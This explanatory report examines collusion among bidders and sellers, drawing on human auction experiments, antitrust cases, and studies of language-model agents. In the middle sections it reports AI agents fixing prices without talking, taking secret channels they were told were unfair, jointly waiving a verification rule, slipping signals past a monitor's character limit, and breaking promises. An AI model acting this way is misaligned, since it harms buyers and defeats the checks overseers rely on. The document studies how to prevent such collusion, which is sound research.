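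People who can talk may be better at finding a price both accept. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. In Bonn, only one of the bidders could make an offer, and only once per round. Bidders also communicate through offers, because the size of an offer hints at how much the item is worth to the bidder making it.

In first-price auctions, the seller earned less even when no bribe was accepted. The average price in those rounds was 33.0, about 6 points lower than in sessions without bribes, because bidders took small offers as a sign of weak competition and bid less. In second-price auctions, where the best bid doesn't depend on the rival's value, the price hardly changed.

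Other experiments show that the form of the payment matters. Noussair and Seres (2017), in *The Effect of Collusion on Efficiency in Experimental Auctions*, let bidders either compete or join a ring whose members could talk and hold a knockout, and a large majority joined. Hinloopen and Onderstal, as described by Llorente-Saguer and Zultan, instead fixed the payment to each of two losers at a quarter of the item's value. Every ring in their first-price auctions collapsed, because a member could gain much more than that by slightly outbidding the chosen winner.

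### Rings that paid and rings that didn't

Real bidding rings often pay their members, but many may not. Agranov and Yariv counted 438 bid-rigging cases among the antitrust cases the US Department of Justice had filed since 1994. The department explicitly mentioned transfers in 148 of them, about a third. The true share among all rings could be higher, because case descriptions may omit payments, or lower, because payments leave records that help investigators and may make rings that pay more likely to get caught.

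Some of the cases closely resemble the laboratory auctions. Before bidding for work at Raleigh-Durham Airport, a group of electrical contractors agreed that A-A-A Electric would submit the lowest bid. A-A-A paid the others after receiving its final payment for the job. One of the longest records of such payments comes from a ring of stamp dealers in the 1990s. Asker's *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* analyses more than 1,700 of the ring's internal auctions, known as knockouts, and estimates that the ring harmed outside bidders about as much as it harmed sellers.

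*A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) compares a bidding ring that made side payments with one that apparently did not. Dairies in Florida and Texas rigged auctions for school milk contracts during the 1980s, and all 17 accused firms pleaded guilty. The Florida firms paid each other to stay out of auctions or submit deliberately high bids. Pesendorfer found no legal evidence of side payments in Texas, though there may have been some.

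| | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Legal evidence of side payments | Yes | None found |
| Contracts per year | 239 | 136 |
| Contracts that stayed with the previous year's supplier | 41% | 79% |
| Year-to-year variation in firms' shares of contracts (standard deviation, log-odds scale) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Typical winning bid per half pint, in 1982 dollars | 13.1 cents | 13.6 cents |

The Florida ring could let contracts move to whichever member had the lowest costs that year and pay the rest. The Texas ring had to use contracts to keep every member satisfied. When a Texas firm lost one school district to another member, it typically gained a different one in the same year, so its share hardly changed.

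The two rings charged similar prices but may have overcharged by different amounts. Raw milk cost about 18 per cent more in Florida, while Texas dairies delivered over much longer distances and faced fewer bidders per contract. But the Texas ring survived without known payments, and its members won roughly three-quarters of the contracts year after year.

In Pesendorfer's model, a ring can do this by having each member rank all the contracts by how much it wants them. Each contract goes to the member that ranks it highest, and a coin toss settles ties. Members have no reason to lie, because moving one contract up the list means moving another down.

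Colluding bidders who can't pay each other do better by dividing two items together than by tossing a coin for each. Suppose two bidders' values for each item are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Half the time they prefer different items, so each gets its favourite, worth 66.7 on average. Otherwise they toss a coin for each item, and the average value is 50. Overall they earn 58.3 per item, compared with 50 if they always toss a coin and 66.7 if they can pay each other. Competing would earn them 33.3, so a ban on payments removes a quarter of the gain from colluding, instead of the half it would remove if they always tossed a coin.

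As the number of contracts grows, the profit per contract of a ring that makes no payments approaches what it would earn with them. This works only if a member's costs vary from one contract to the next, because otherwise its ranking of the contracts gives the others no useful information. Pesendorfer argues that a ring with many contracts to share may do best without payments, because they also raise the risk of prosecution. A buyer who suspects collusion should therefore offer one large contract instead of many small ones. A ban on payments would probably have led the Florida dairies to move towards the Texas system rather than compete.

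### From people to AI agents

In a single auction, an AI agent has as little reason as a person to let another bidder win without being paid. Communication also seems to increase collusion among both people and AI agents. In the simulated markets of *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other.

It is less certain that AI agents would keep unenforceable promises. People may pay out of guilt, a sense of fairness or a wish to return a favour. Agranov and Yariv compare their auctions to the trust game, in which one person can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient may send some back. In a well-known version, 12 of 28 recipients sent money back. But simple models of people who care about others' earnings didn't fit the auction data. Such people would have bid low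 in second-price auctions even without messages, to let their opponents win at a low price, but the participants did not.

An agent that pursued only its principal's profit would keep the money, and a partner that expected this would refuse to stand aside. A ban on voluntary payments would then change little in one-off auctions. An agent that had learned human habits of fairness in training might pay half, as people do. The laboratory stakes were at most a dollar per auction, so even people might be less generous with larger sums.

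Agents might also replace trust with software that holds the winner's money and releases it automatically when the other agent stays out of the bidding. Agranov and Yariv suspect that more elaborate ways to pay would have produced more collusion than they saw. But bidders in the Bonn experiment refused many binding offers that would have made them better off, which suggests that enforcement alone isn't enough. An agent that estimated its chances more accurately and did not mind an unequal split would accept more such offers.

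## Do AI agents collude less when channels between them are closed?

Closing a channel between AI agents reduces collusion in some experiments, but pricing agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Hiding a rival's past prices, exposing private messages and fining suspicious behaviour had clearer effects than blocking messages. In one experiment, a channel too narrow for the agents' task helped cause the collusion. Agents could not pay each other in any of these studies, so predictions about a ban on payments still rest on theory and on experiments with people.

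### Pricing agents with no way to talk

Economists first saw collusion without messages in programs much simpler than language models. Calvano and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable it expects each price to be, given the prices both sellers charged last time. The program tries many prices at random at first, updates the table after each round, and gradually settles on the prices it expects to be most profitable. These programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found the same with language models. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* reports that those models held prices 30 to 40 per cent above the competitive level. Changing the wording of the prompt changed the size of the markup but didn't remove it.

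The sellers in these experiments were nearly identical. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether the result holds when sellers differ. Two sellers, each run by a small version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, offered similar products that cost $1 to supply. In each round, each seller set a price, then saw the other's price and its own sales and profit. The competitive price was $1.47, which is above cost because the products were not perfect substitutes. A single owner of both products would have charged $1.92. The prompt told each seller how much to value future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for impatient ones.

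Patient pairs settled at about $1.80 in all ten runs, after an average of 195 rounds. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned avoiding a price war. Impatient pairs charged the competitive price, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

| Sellers | Average final price | Compared with $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | +22% |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | +10% |
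| Two patient, but one cannot see the other's past prices | $1.58 | +7% |
| Two patient, one using a larger model than the other | $1.78 | +21% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | +8% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | +36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | +11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | +3% |

Hiding one seller's past prices from the other comes closest of these changes to closing a channel, and it removed about two-thirds of the markup. In a typical run, the seller that could see only its own results stayed at $1.60. The other seller tried $1.65, got no response, then undercut its rival at $1.55. A seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't see, so its rival has less reason to keep prices high.

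This fits the advice to auctioneers to keep bids secret, but a shop that shows its prices to customers also shows them to its rivals. Hiding prices is more practical in sealed bidding and private contracts. Keppo and colleagues hid prices from only one of the two sellers, so the effect of hiding them from both is unknown.

More sellers made collusion harder to sustain, but the table overstates the effect because its percentages compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Applying the study's demand formula to five sellers gives a competitive price of about $1.31. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but their lowest price in the final round averaged about 15 per cent above that. The three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price the formula gives for them, $2.00.

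### How agents find the same plan

Theory explains why a high price can last, but not how sellers arrive at one without discussing it. They may settle on a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each party expects the other to choose it. Two people trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking would match once in a hundred tries if they chose at random. People do much better than that because many of them pick 1, 50 or 100.

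*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions of this kind. About 50 people in each of two cities had answered the same questions in an earlier study. When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more often than people did. When told to match a partner, they did about as well as people on one set of questions and clearly worse on the other, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less. Longer reasoning did not help, and sometimes ended in an arbitrary choice such as the first option on the list.

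Another of their games looks more like dividing up a market. Two players have different positions on a board with several disks, and each privately assigns every disk to one of them. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The open model GPT-oss-120B, paired with choices that people had made earlier, behaved much like a program that gives each disk to the nearest player. It earned 28.5 points on average, and its human partners earned 32.0. It earned slightly less when told to be greedy (27.3 points) than when told to cooperate (29.1).

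These games measure coordination rather than collusion, because nobody outside them loses anything. But two delivery companies could divide a city in the same way, each serving the customers nearest its own depot. Even if they were banned from exchanging messages, a map would still make this division obvious, and rivals that use the same model may be especially likely to choose it.

### Sellers who can send messages

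Sellers who can message each other try harder to collude, but they don't necessarily profit from it. In the *Double Auctions* study, five sellers and five buyers, all run by language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Sellers posted asking prices and buyers posted bids. When a bid reached an asking price, the lot sold at the midpoint between the two. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, which made the competitive price $90. Each seller could send the others one message per round in ten sessions, and sellers had no channel in another ten.

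A separate model read the sellers' written reasoning and found significantly more signs of coordination when sellers could message each other. Their asking prices were also higher and grew more alike over time. But buyers could hold out for a better price, and the average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, with overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals. Sellers' total profit was about $451 with messages and $613 without, though these intervals also overlap. Dividing profits by average margins suggests that sellers who could message each other sold about half as many lots.

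Monitoring had a clearer effect on prices. In further sessions, the sellers were warned that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. If the overseer, another language model, gave any round's messages its highest collusion score, all sellers could send at most five characters per message from then on. The average trade price fell to $86.24.

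This test changed three things at once: the sellers knew about the monitoring, faced a threat and had less room to write. Their average price was slightly lower than that of sellers with no channel, so the warning may have mattered as much as the limit, but the difference is too small to be sure. Some sellers kept signalling within the limit by sending "~" for steady prices or "↓" for a cut. The five-character limit also left enough room for an exact price, such as 95.40.

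Monitoring lost its effect when the prompt included a message from the chief executive that threatened to decommission agents with poor profit margins. The average price rose to $96.26 without oversight and $96.16 with it. However, the message also said that management was tracking the average price of each agent's trades, so a seller could have held out for a high price without colluding.

### Private channels within a team

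The sellers in *Double Auctions* were competitors, whereas *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were supposed to work together. In one task, agents representing software engineers discussed a list of jobs on a shared message board, and then each chose one. The team scored well if its members completed important jobs, used their skills and didn't duplicate work. In some runs, two agents picked at random also had a private channel, with no suggestion that they use it against the others.

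To measure collusion in words, the researchers had a language model rate the agents' messages from 0 to 5. To measure it in actions, they calculated how much each agent could have gained by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if its members could have gained less this way than the rest of the team.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the rating for words by 0.51 points on average. It raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but the confidence interval included zero (−0.52 to 1.19), so there was no detectable effect on actions. Nakamura and colleagues call this pattern "collusion on paper". They found a significant advantage when they ran GPT-4.1 mini 50 times, but they had chosen that model because it stood out in the first round of tests.

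Even the increase in collusive talk is hard to interpret. In one private message, an agent claims a job that suits its skills, suggests a different kind of job for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. That is ordinary teamwork, even though the other agents can't see it. The private channel also let the pair send more messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication.

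Exposing private messages worked well against agents instructed to collude, even though their channel stayed open. A monitoring model read the channel and posted to the shared board any plans to divide jobs. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 mini, this cut the pair's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

A hospital version of the task suggests that controlling resources can matter more than being able to talk. Agents manage patients and supplies, and one agent provides supplies the others need. Colluding groups that included this agent reliably got what they wanted. Groups made up only of departments in the same hospital also had a private channel, but they often failed because they could take fewer useful actions. Limits on the agent that provides supplies might therefore do more to prevent collusion than limits on messages between departments, although Nakamura and colleagues did not test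 such limits.

### Accepting the offer of a secret channel

A rule against private channels would be easier to enforce if agents refused to use them. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents two secret advantages in four-player games. These were a private channel to a partner and a strategic hint that only the partners could see, such as advice not to challenge each other's bluffs. The researchers told agents that these tools were secret and unfair to the other players, and there was no penalty for refusing.

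Ten of twelve models accepted both tools, the private channel and the hint, at least 98 per cent of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, and both often accepted the same tools when the offer didn't mention unfairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then took the private channel every time and the hint about half the time. It had also refused openly available tools that gave every player the same help, so its earlier refusals may not have been about fairness. Zeng and Rudzicz found that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the tools when the offer mentioned unfairness but accepted them when it didn't.

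A channel needs two willing agents, so an agent that refuses can stop another from colluding. GPT-4.1 accepted the private channel every time, but only 30 per cent of its acceptances led to a working channel, mainly because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner. In Zeng and Rudzicz's tests, partners with an open channel coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead in points. The tests used four small open models, so the results are weaker evidence of how effectively stronger agents would use such a channel.

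These results suggest that voluntary compliance is unreliable. A marketplace that wanted to prevent private channels would have to block them in its own software. It would also need to test agents with neutrally worded offers, because some agents look safer than they are when an offer is described as unfair.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule with fines

An operator can forbid and punish collusion instead of closing channels. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a prohibition in the agents' prompts with one that carried fines. It used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms made two goods and could not send each other messages. Lin and colleagues (2024) had shown that language models often divide such a market, with each firm concentrating on one good.

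In the version of the market Lin and colleagues used, each firm makes one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50. The price of each good starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every two units sold. If the firms compete, each good sells for about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, with each making only its cheaper good and producing the most profitable amount, the price is $70 and each earns $1,800.

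Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three models in matching and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. The first condition had no rule. In the second, the prompt included a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally short suspensions from the market.

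| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe market division | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made little difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 mini agents divided the market more with the ban than without it. But Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini responded to instructions against collusion in their pricing game. The effect of a written rule may therefore depend on the market and the wording as well as the model.

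Fines reduced market division in all six pairings. The researchers reason that collusion stops being profitable when p × S is at least the extra profit from colluding, where p is the chance that evidence leads to a penalty and S is the expected loss from that penalty. If colluding brings in an extra $100 and a penalty follows half the time, the penalty must cost at least $200. Fines can deter agents that don't agree with the rule, but this required frequent action, with 427 fines in 90 runs.

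But the program based its fines on the same kinds of measurements that the researchers used to score collusion. Firms could lower their scores by spreading production across both goods, whether or not customers benefited. The score is also a poor guide to prices. Lin and colleagues often saw the two firms make about 80 and 5 units of a good. That split would count as severe market division, yet the price would be $57.50, lower than under competition. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fines change agents' behaviour, but weaker evidence that they protect buyers.

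### A channel too narrow for the task

The experiments so far treat a channel as something agents might use to collude. In a set-up by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), the channel's limits gave agents a reason to break the rules together. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used the same set-up to see what would end such collusion.

Two agents each check a piece of computer code for bugs and then decide whether to accept the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after seeing the complete log of the other's checks. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the agents have only two rounds of messages, with a limit of 200 characters each. Neither can see a complete log, so an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting everything. However, an agent earns 10 points whenever its verdict matches the true quality of the work, and accepting usually earns the points.

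Many pairs therefore began to accept short summaries instead of logs. Some pairs agreed to this in their messages, while in others an agent relaxed the rule privately. Shi and colleagues found joint violations in 94 per cent of runs across ten models. This is collusion in the sense of cooperation that breaks the agents' rules, although much of the work they accepted this way may have been sound.

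The collusion had two causes, the limit on information and the reward. If the logs had fit through the channel, an agent could have followed the rule and earned the reward, so the pair would have had no reason to waive the check. When Cahyono ran 15 pairs of each of three models with an equally narrow channel but no reward, the two agents in a pair never both accepted.

For each model, Cahyono then took 15 pairs of agents that had already started colluding and changed one condition at a time. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

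| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each violation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and one agent loses its memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

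The collusion outlasted its reward because the agents remembered accepting summaries and their reasons for doing so. Wiping one agent's memory amounted to replacing it with a newcomer. The wiped agent followed the rule, but its partner kept accepting unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of cases. If the reward continued, most pairs of DeepSeek and Gemini agents and half the GPT-6-Luna pairs were colluding again within five episodes. These rates may overstate how persistent collusion usually is, since Cahyono selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes.

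Widening the channel worked in all three models. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs and planted bugs in one agent's work. The former colluders accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases, almost exactly as often as agents with no history of collusion. Unlike the other tests, this one measured how often agents accepted faulty work, not all unverified work. But it shows that the agents resumed proper checks as soon as they could, without any penalty.

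A limit on transfers could create the same problem outside the laboratory. Suppose a buyer's agent must inspect a supplier's full safety records before it pays, and a new rule stops the supplier's agent from sending more than a summary. If both agents earn credit for completed orders, both have a reason to accept the summary. A regulator that limits information therefore needs to check which duties depend on it, and either exempt that information or change the duties.

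More information can also protect honest agents from dishonest ones. In one of the *Colosseum* tests, colluding agents spread a false claim about when another agent was available for meetings. Eight of 40 agents' beliefs were false when the agents had only messages to go on, but none were when they could all see a reliable record of that agent's calendar. False claims also tended to spread less in networks where agents could easily check with others.

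### Payments between agents

None of these studies compares language-model agents that can pay each other with agents that can't. The agents in the pricing and Cournot markets had no means of payment and often colluded anyway, which supports the theory that rivals who meet repeatedly can collude without side payments. But these experiments can't show how much more the agents would have colluded if they had been able to pay each other.

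Other work has used money to discourage collusion. One intervention Cahyono lists requires agents to put down a deposit, which they lose if they are caught colluding. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that such deposits reduced collusion among agents that act in a physical or simulated space. Because the deposit is a penalty, this finding doesn't show what happens when agents can't reward each other.

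The biggest gap in the evidence concerns agents that meet only once. In Agranov and Yariv's experiments with people, payments made a large difference to collusion between strangers, but the market experiments with language models put the same agents together repeatedly. A direct test would put language-model bidders in one-off auctions and allow or block messages and payments separately, so that some bidders could pay but not talk. Repeating the test with bidders who meet many times would check the prediction that a ban matters less when agents can return favours.

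## What can agents trade when transfers are blocked?

Agents that cannot transfer resources to each other can still trade work, votes, purchases, discounts and restraint. A ban on transfers has to specify which acts it forbids, so agents can move value through other acts instead. This shift is called substitution, and a permitted act that carries value or information this way is called an implicit channel. One example, from the theory of repeated auctions, is letting a rival win the next contract.

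A bidding ring can survive a ban on payments even if the substitute wastes much of its value. In the holiday-room auction, the first user, who would pay up to $300, got the room for $100 because the second user's assistant took $50 not to bid. If the booking platform forbids such payments, the first user's assistant could instead buy the other's list of restaurant tips for $50. If the platform forbids that too, the assistant could send the second user a case of wine, which is not money, compute, credentials or information. Say the wine costs $80 and the second user values it at $50. The first user then spends $180 to get the room and is $120 ahead, compared with $100 from competing. Collusion remains worthwhile as long as a reward the second user will accept costs the first user less than $100, so nearly half the money can be wasted. The ban on payments makes this collusion less profitable,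 but prevents it only if every substitute wastes more than that.

### Promises of work in place of energy

Language-model agents sometimes make such trades without being told to. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built simulated worlds that started with six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its language model, and dropped out when it had none left. Each day there were three computer-security puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and solving them was the only source of new energy. Agents could message each other, give each other energy and stand for election. In most of the worlds, the winner of the election decided who got the puzzles.

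In four worlds, Zhang and Shang made energy worthless. Agents could still see their balances and send each other energy, but running out had no consequences. The table compares these worlds with matching ones in which energy mattered.

| | Energy matters | Energy worthless | Change, GPT worlds | Change, DeepSeek worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers of energy | 41 | 1 | −39 | −1 |
| Transfers that kept an agent going | 12 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
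| Promises of a task | 9 | 36 | 0 | +27 |
| Promises kept | 3 | 9 | 0 | +6 |
| Votes exchanged for a task | 2 | 5 | 0 | +3 |

Transfers almost vanished and promises quadrupled, but these changes happened in different worlds, so the totals don't show that agents replaced transfers with promises. GPT agents stopped sending energy and promised no more tasks than before. DeepSeek agents, which had hardly sent any energy before, account for the whole rise in promises. Each model ran only two of the four worlds, so a single unusual world could strongly affect the result.

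Part of the rise may be due to agents lasting longer. No agent dropped out when energy was worthless, so the six agents had a total of 150 agent-days to campaign and make promises, compared with an average of about 66 across the twelve worlds of the main experiment, where energy mattered.

Making energy worthless also differs from banning transfers because it removes the need for rescues. Agents often used energy to rescue each other. In the main experiment, 34 transfers went to agents that had too little energy for the next day's charge, and 32 of those gave the recipient enough. Under a ban, agents would still run short and would have more reason to look for another way to get energy, such as selling their votes for a puzzle. A direct test of a ban would keep energy valuable and switch off the transfer tool.

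A promise of work was also a poor substitute for a payment. A candidate had to win the election before it could keep its promise, and agents received the promised task in only 9 of the 36 cases. One candidate offered another agent a task and first choice of category in return for its support. The candidate won, gave the next three tasks to others, and afterwards told the agent that it had broken its promise.

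### Subcontracts for losing bidders

Bidding rings run by people offer better evidence of substitution, because their members faced a real prohibition and had good reason to avoid open payments. In *United States v. Modern Electric Co* (1986), a federal appeals court upheld convictions for rigging bids on an electrical contract in Boone, North Carolina. The conspirators agreed that Haynes Electric would submit the lowest bid. Almost two years after Haynes won the contract, Modern Electric cashed a cheque for $4,998, which the court described as an illegal payoff for its part in the scheme.

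A subcontract can carry the same reward and look like ordinary business. Suppose a road builder wins a rigged contract and pays one of the losing bidders $200,000 to do the paving. The work costs the loser $170,000, so the loser gains $30,000 for standing aside. If other firms would charge $180,000, an auditor could in principle notice that the winner overpaid by $20,000. But the winner could also reward the loser in a way no price check would detect, by paying the market price of $180,000 and giving the loser a $10,000 profit that would otherwise have gone to another firm.

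The FTC, one of the two US federal competition agencies, says bid rigging can take the form of subcontracts to losing bidders or joint ventures that submit a single bid. The Justice Department counts such subcontracts among its warning signs, according to *DOJ and State Government Agencies Focus on Antitrust Violations in Government Procurement* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. The briefing also describes an arrangement without any rigged bid, in which one of several contractors on the same government framework contract declines to compete for another's existing work in exchange for a share of it as a subcontractor.

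US courts have treated subcontract work as part of a bid-rigging conspiracy. According to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Northern Improvement Company* (1987), the court in *United States v. Inryco* (1981) held that such a conspiracy continued after the firms submitted their bids, because subcontract work, purchase orders and payments all furthered its purpose.

AI agents that delegate tasks to one another could use the same method. An agent that won a software contract could subcontract part of the job to a rival as a reward for agreeing to bid high. The work might be real and fairly priced, and the rival might even be the best choice for it. A rule that exempts payments for genuine services would therefore allow this reward.

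### Purchases from rivals

Manufacturers in several price-fixing cartels compensated each other by buying each other's products. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the five main producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, did this in the early 1990s. Each firm had a sales quota and reported its sales every month to an executive at Ajinomoto, the largest member. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less. The five largest producers of citric acid ran a similar "buy-back system" from 1991 to 1995. At a meeting in November 1991, they calculated that Haarmann & Reimer needed to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland.

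Buying goods from a rival can have the same effect as paying it cash. Suppose two firms each have a quota of 100 tons, produce at $600 a ton and sell at a fixed price of $1,000. One sells 110 tons and the other 90, so their profits are $44,000 and $36,000. If the first firm buys 10 tons from the second for $10,000 and uses them to fill its own orders instead of producing them, each firm earns $40,000, just as if the first had paid the second $4,000.

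| | Firm over quota | Firm under quota |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to customers | 110 tons | 90 tons |
| Profit before the buy-back | $44,000 | $36,000 |
| Produced after the buy-back | 100 tons | 100 tons |
| Profit after the buy-back | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The purchase has moved $4,000 of profit from one firm to the other. Anyone who inspected it would find real goods sold at the price every other customer pays, because the cartel has raised that price for everyone.

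Earlier cartels used cash openly. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country whose producers exceeded their quota paid $4 a ton into a common fund, and a country that fell short received $2 a ton. *Balancing the Conspiracy's Books* (Leslie, 2018) points out that cartels were legal in European countries at the time. Where they are illegal, paying a competitor for nothing in return looks suspicious and leaves records, and Leslie argues that this led some cartels to buy from each other instead. These purchases also give rivals an excuse to meet and discuss prices. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006), which reviews about 20 European Commission decisions, also describes buy-backs as a way to compensate members.

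The change was far from complete. Leslie mentions a modern graphite electrode cartel that began with side payments, and about a third of the US bid-rigging cases that Agranov and Yariv counted mention transfers.

A seller can also transfer value to a buyer by offering a discount. In the 1920s, Dow Chemical wanted to keep the aluminium producer Alcoa out of the magnesium business. According to Leslie, Dow sold Alcoa magnesium at 55 cents a pound, 20 cents below the market price, and Alcoa stayed out. Each 1,000 pounds gave Alcoa a benefit of $200, but the ledger would show a $550 payment from Alcoa to Dow, so a supervisor who looked only for payments to Alcoa would have found none.

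Courts have not always recognised purchases between rivals as compensation. In a 2017 case, manufacturers of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, had raised their prices in parallel 31 times, but a US appeals court gave the sales between them no weight as evidence of collusion. Leslie thinks the court was wrong to disregard these sales, though a firm may also have an honest reason to buy from a rival, such as a breakdown at its own plant.

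Buy-backs are more vulnerable to limits on information than to limits on payments. Lysine and citric acid producers negotiated prices privately with each customer, so nobody could see how much a rival had sold. Each firm had to report its own sales, and it had a reason to understate them because high sales could oblige it to buy from the others. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors. A false report is easy to detect when everyone knows total demand, because the reported sales don't add up to it. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that firms can have reason to report truthfully even when they cannot observe total demand, provided that demand isn't too volatile. Without any reports, the firms would not know who owed what, so a rule that kept rivals from exchanging sales figures would deprive them of information that purchases cannot replace.

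### Messages inside bids

Bidders in US spectrum auctions found a way to share information implicitly through the amounts they bid. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio frequency licences in 1994. Bajari and Yeo (2008) explain in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* that the FCC's rules prohibit bidders who have applied for the same markets from discussing or disclosing their strategies.

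One FCC spectrum auction ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 153 registered bidders 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 local markets. Bidding stayed open on all licences until a round passed with no new bids, and after each round everyone could see who had bid what. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) searched the auction's 23,157 bids for signals between bidders.

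Their clearest example involves two telephone companies, US West and McLeod, which were both bidding for Rochester, Minnesota. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod held the top bid at $287,000. The last three digits, 378, were Rochester's market number. McLeod had to offer $345,000 to get Waterloo back, and then bid on Rochester again. US West responded by bidding $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa market where McLeod was leading, and raised its Rochester bid to $1,059,000, after which McLeod gave up Rochester.

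The last three digits identified the market McLeod was to leave, and they could add at most $999 to a bid. US West was in effect offering to leave McLeod's other markets alone if McLeod stopped contesting Rochester. Neither company had to pay the other or talk to it. Cramton and Schwartz stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that some apparent signals may be coincidence.

They found 37 bouts of such retaliation. Bidders used coded digits in 23 of them and simply bid up a market the rival wanted in the other 14. The six bidders that signalled regularly won 476 licences, covering about 40 per cent of the available spectrum by population. On the two-thirds of licences open to every bidder, they paid $2.50 per person in the area covered, while the others paid $4.34. On the licences reserved for smaller companies, where competition was stiffer, both groups paid about the same.

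It is unclear how much of the price gap signalling caused. Sprint paid unusually high prices, and without it the average for non-signallers on the open licences was $3.58. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz found that the signallers paid about $3.06 and the others $4.41. The six signallers may also have been better at finding cheap licences. The auction raised over $2 billion, but the licences that bidders won directly through a signal sold for only $12 million to $18 million less than a statistical model predicted. Cramton and Schwartz suspect a larger indirect loss, because the threat of retaliation may have kept rivals away without any visible signal.

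### Removing the choices

In response, the FCC removed the spare digits by making bidders choose amounts from a menu, starting with its sixteenth auction. In two large auctions, each menu had nine amounts, starting with the lowest acceptable bid and rising in steps of about 10 per cent. Coded messages had been almost free, but they became expensive because even one step above a minimum bid of $313,000 cost an extra $31,000.

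Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions under different rules.

| Auction | Choice of amount | Bidders' identities | Bids above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Any amount | Public | 48.7% |
| 2000–01 | Menu of nine | Public | 1.1% |
| 2006 | Menu of nine | Public | 1.5% |
| 2008 | Menu of one to three | Hidden | 0.03% |

The fall overstates the decline in signalling. Many of the early bids exceeded the minimum only slightly, perhaps because bidders liked round numbers or wanted to beat a rival by a dollar. Only 4.3 per cent were more than 5 per cent above it. Where a menu had only one amount, nobody could bid more than the minimum. Bajari and Yeo also caution that the licences, bidders and industry changed between auctions.

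Bidders had never needed the digits to signal. In the 1996–97 auction, signallers quickly won the licence they wanted in 12 of the 23 bouts with coded digits and in 7 of the 14 without, about half in each case. Cramton and Schwartz predicted that bidders would keep retaliating after the switch to menus, and a 2006 example fits. T-Mobile was leading in Hawaii when a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. T-Mobile immediately bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading and T-Mobile had never bid before. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid on Hawaii again.

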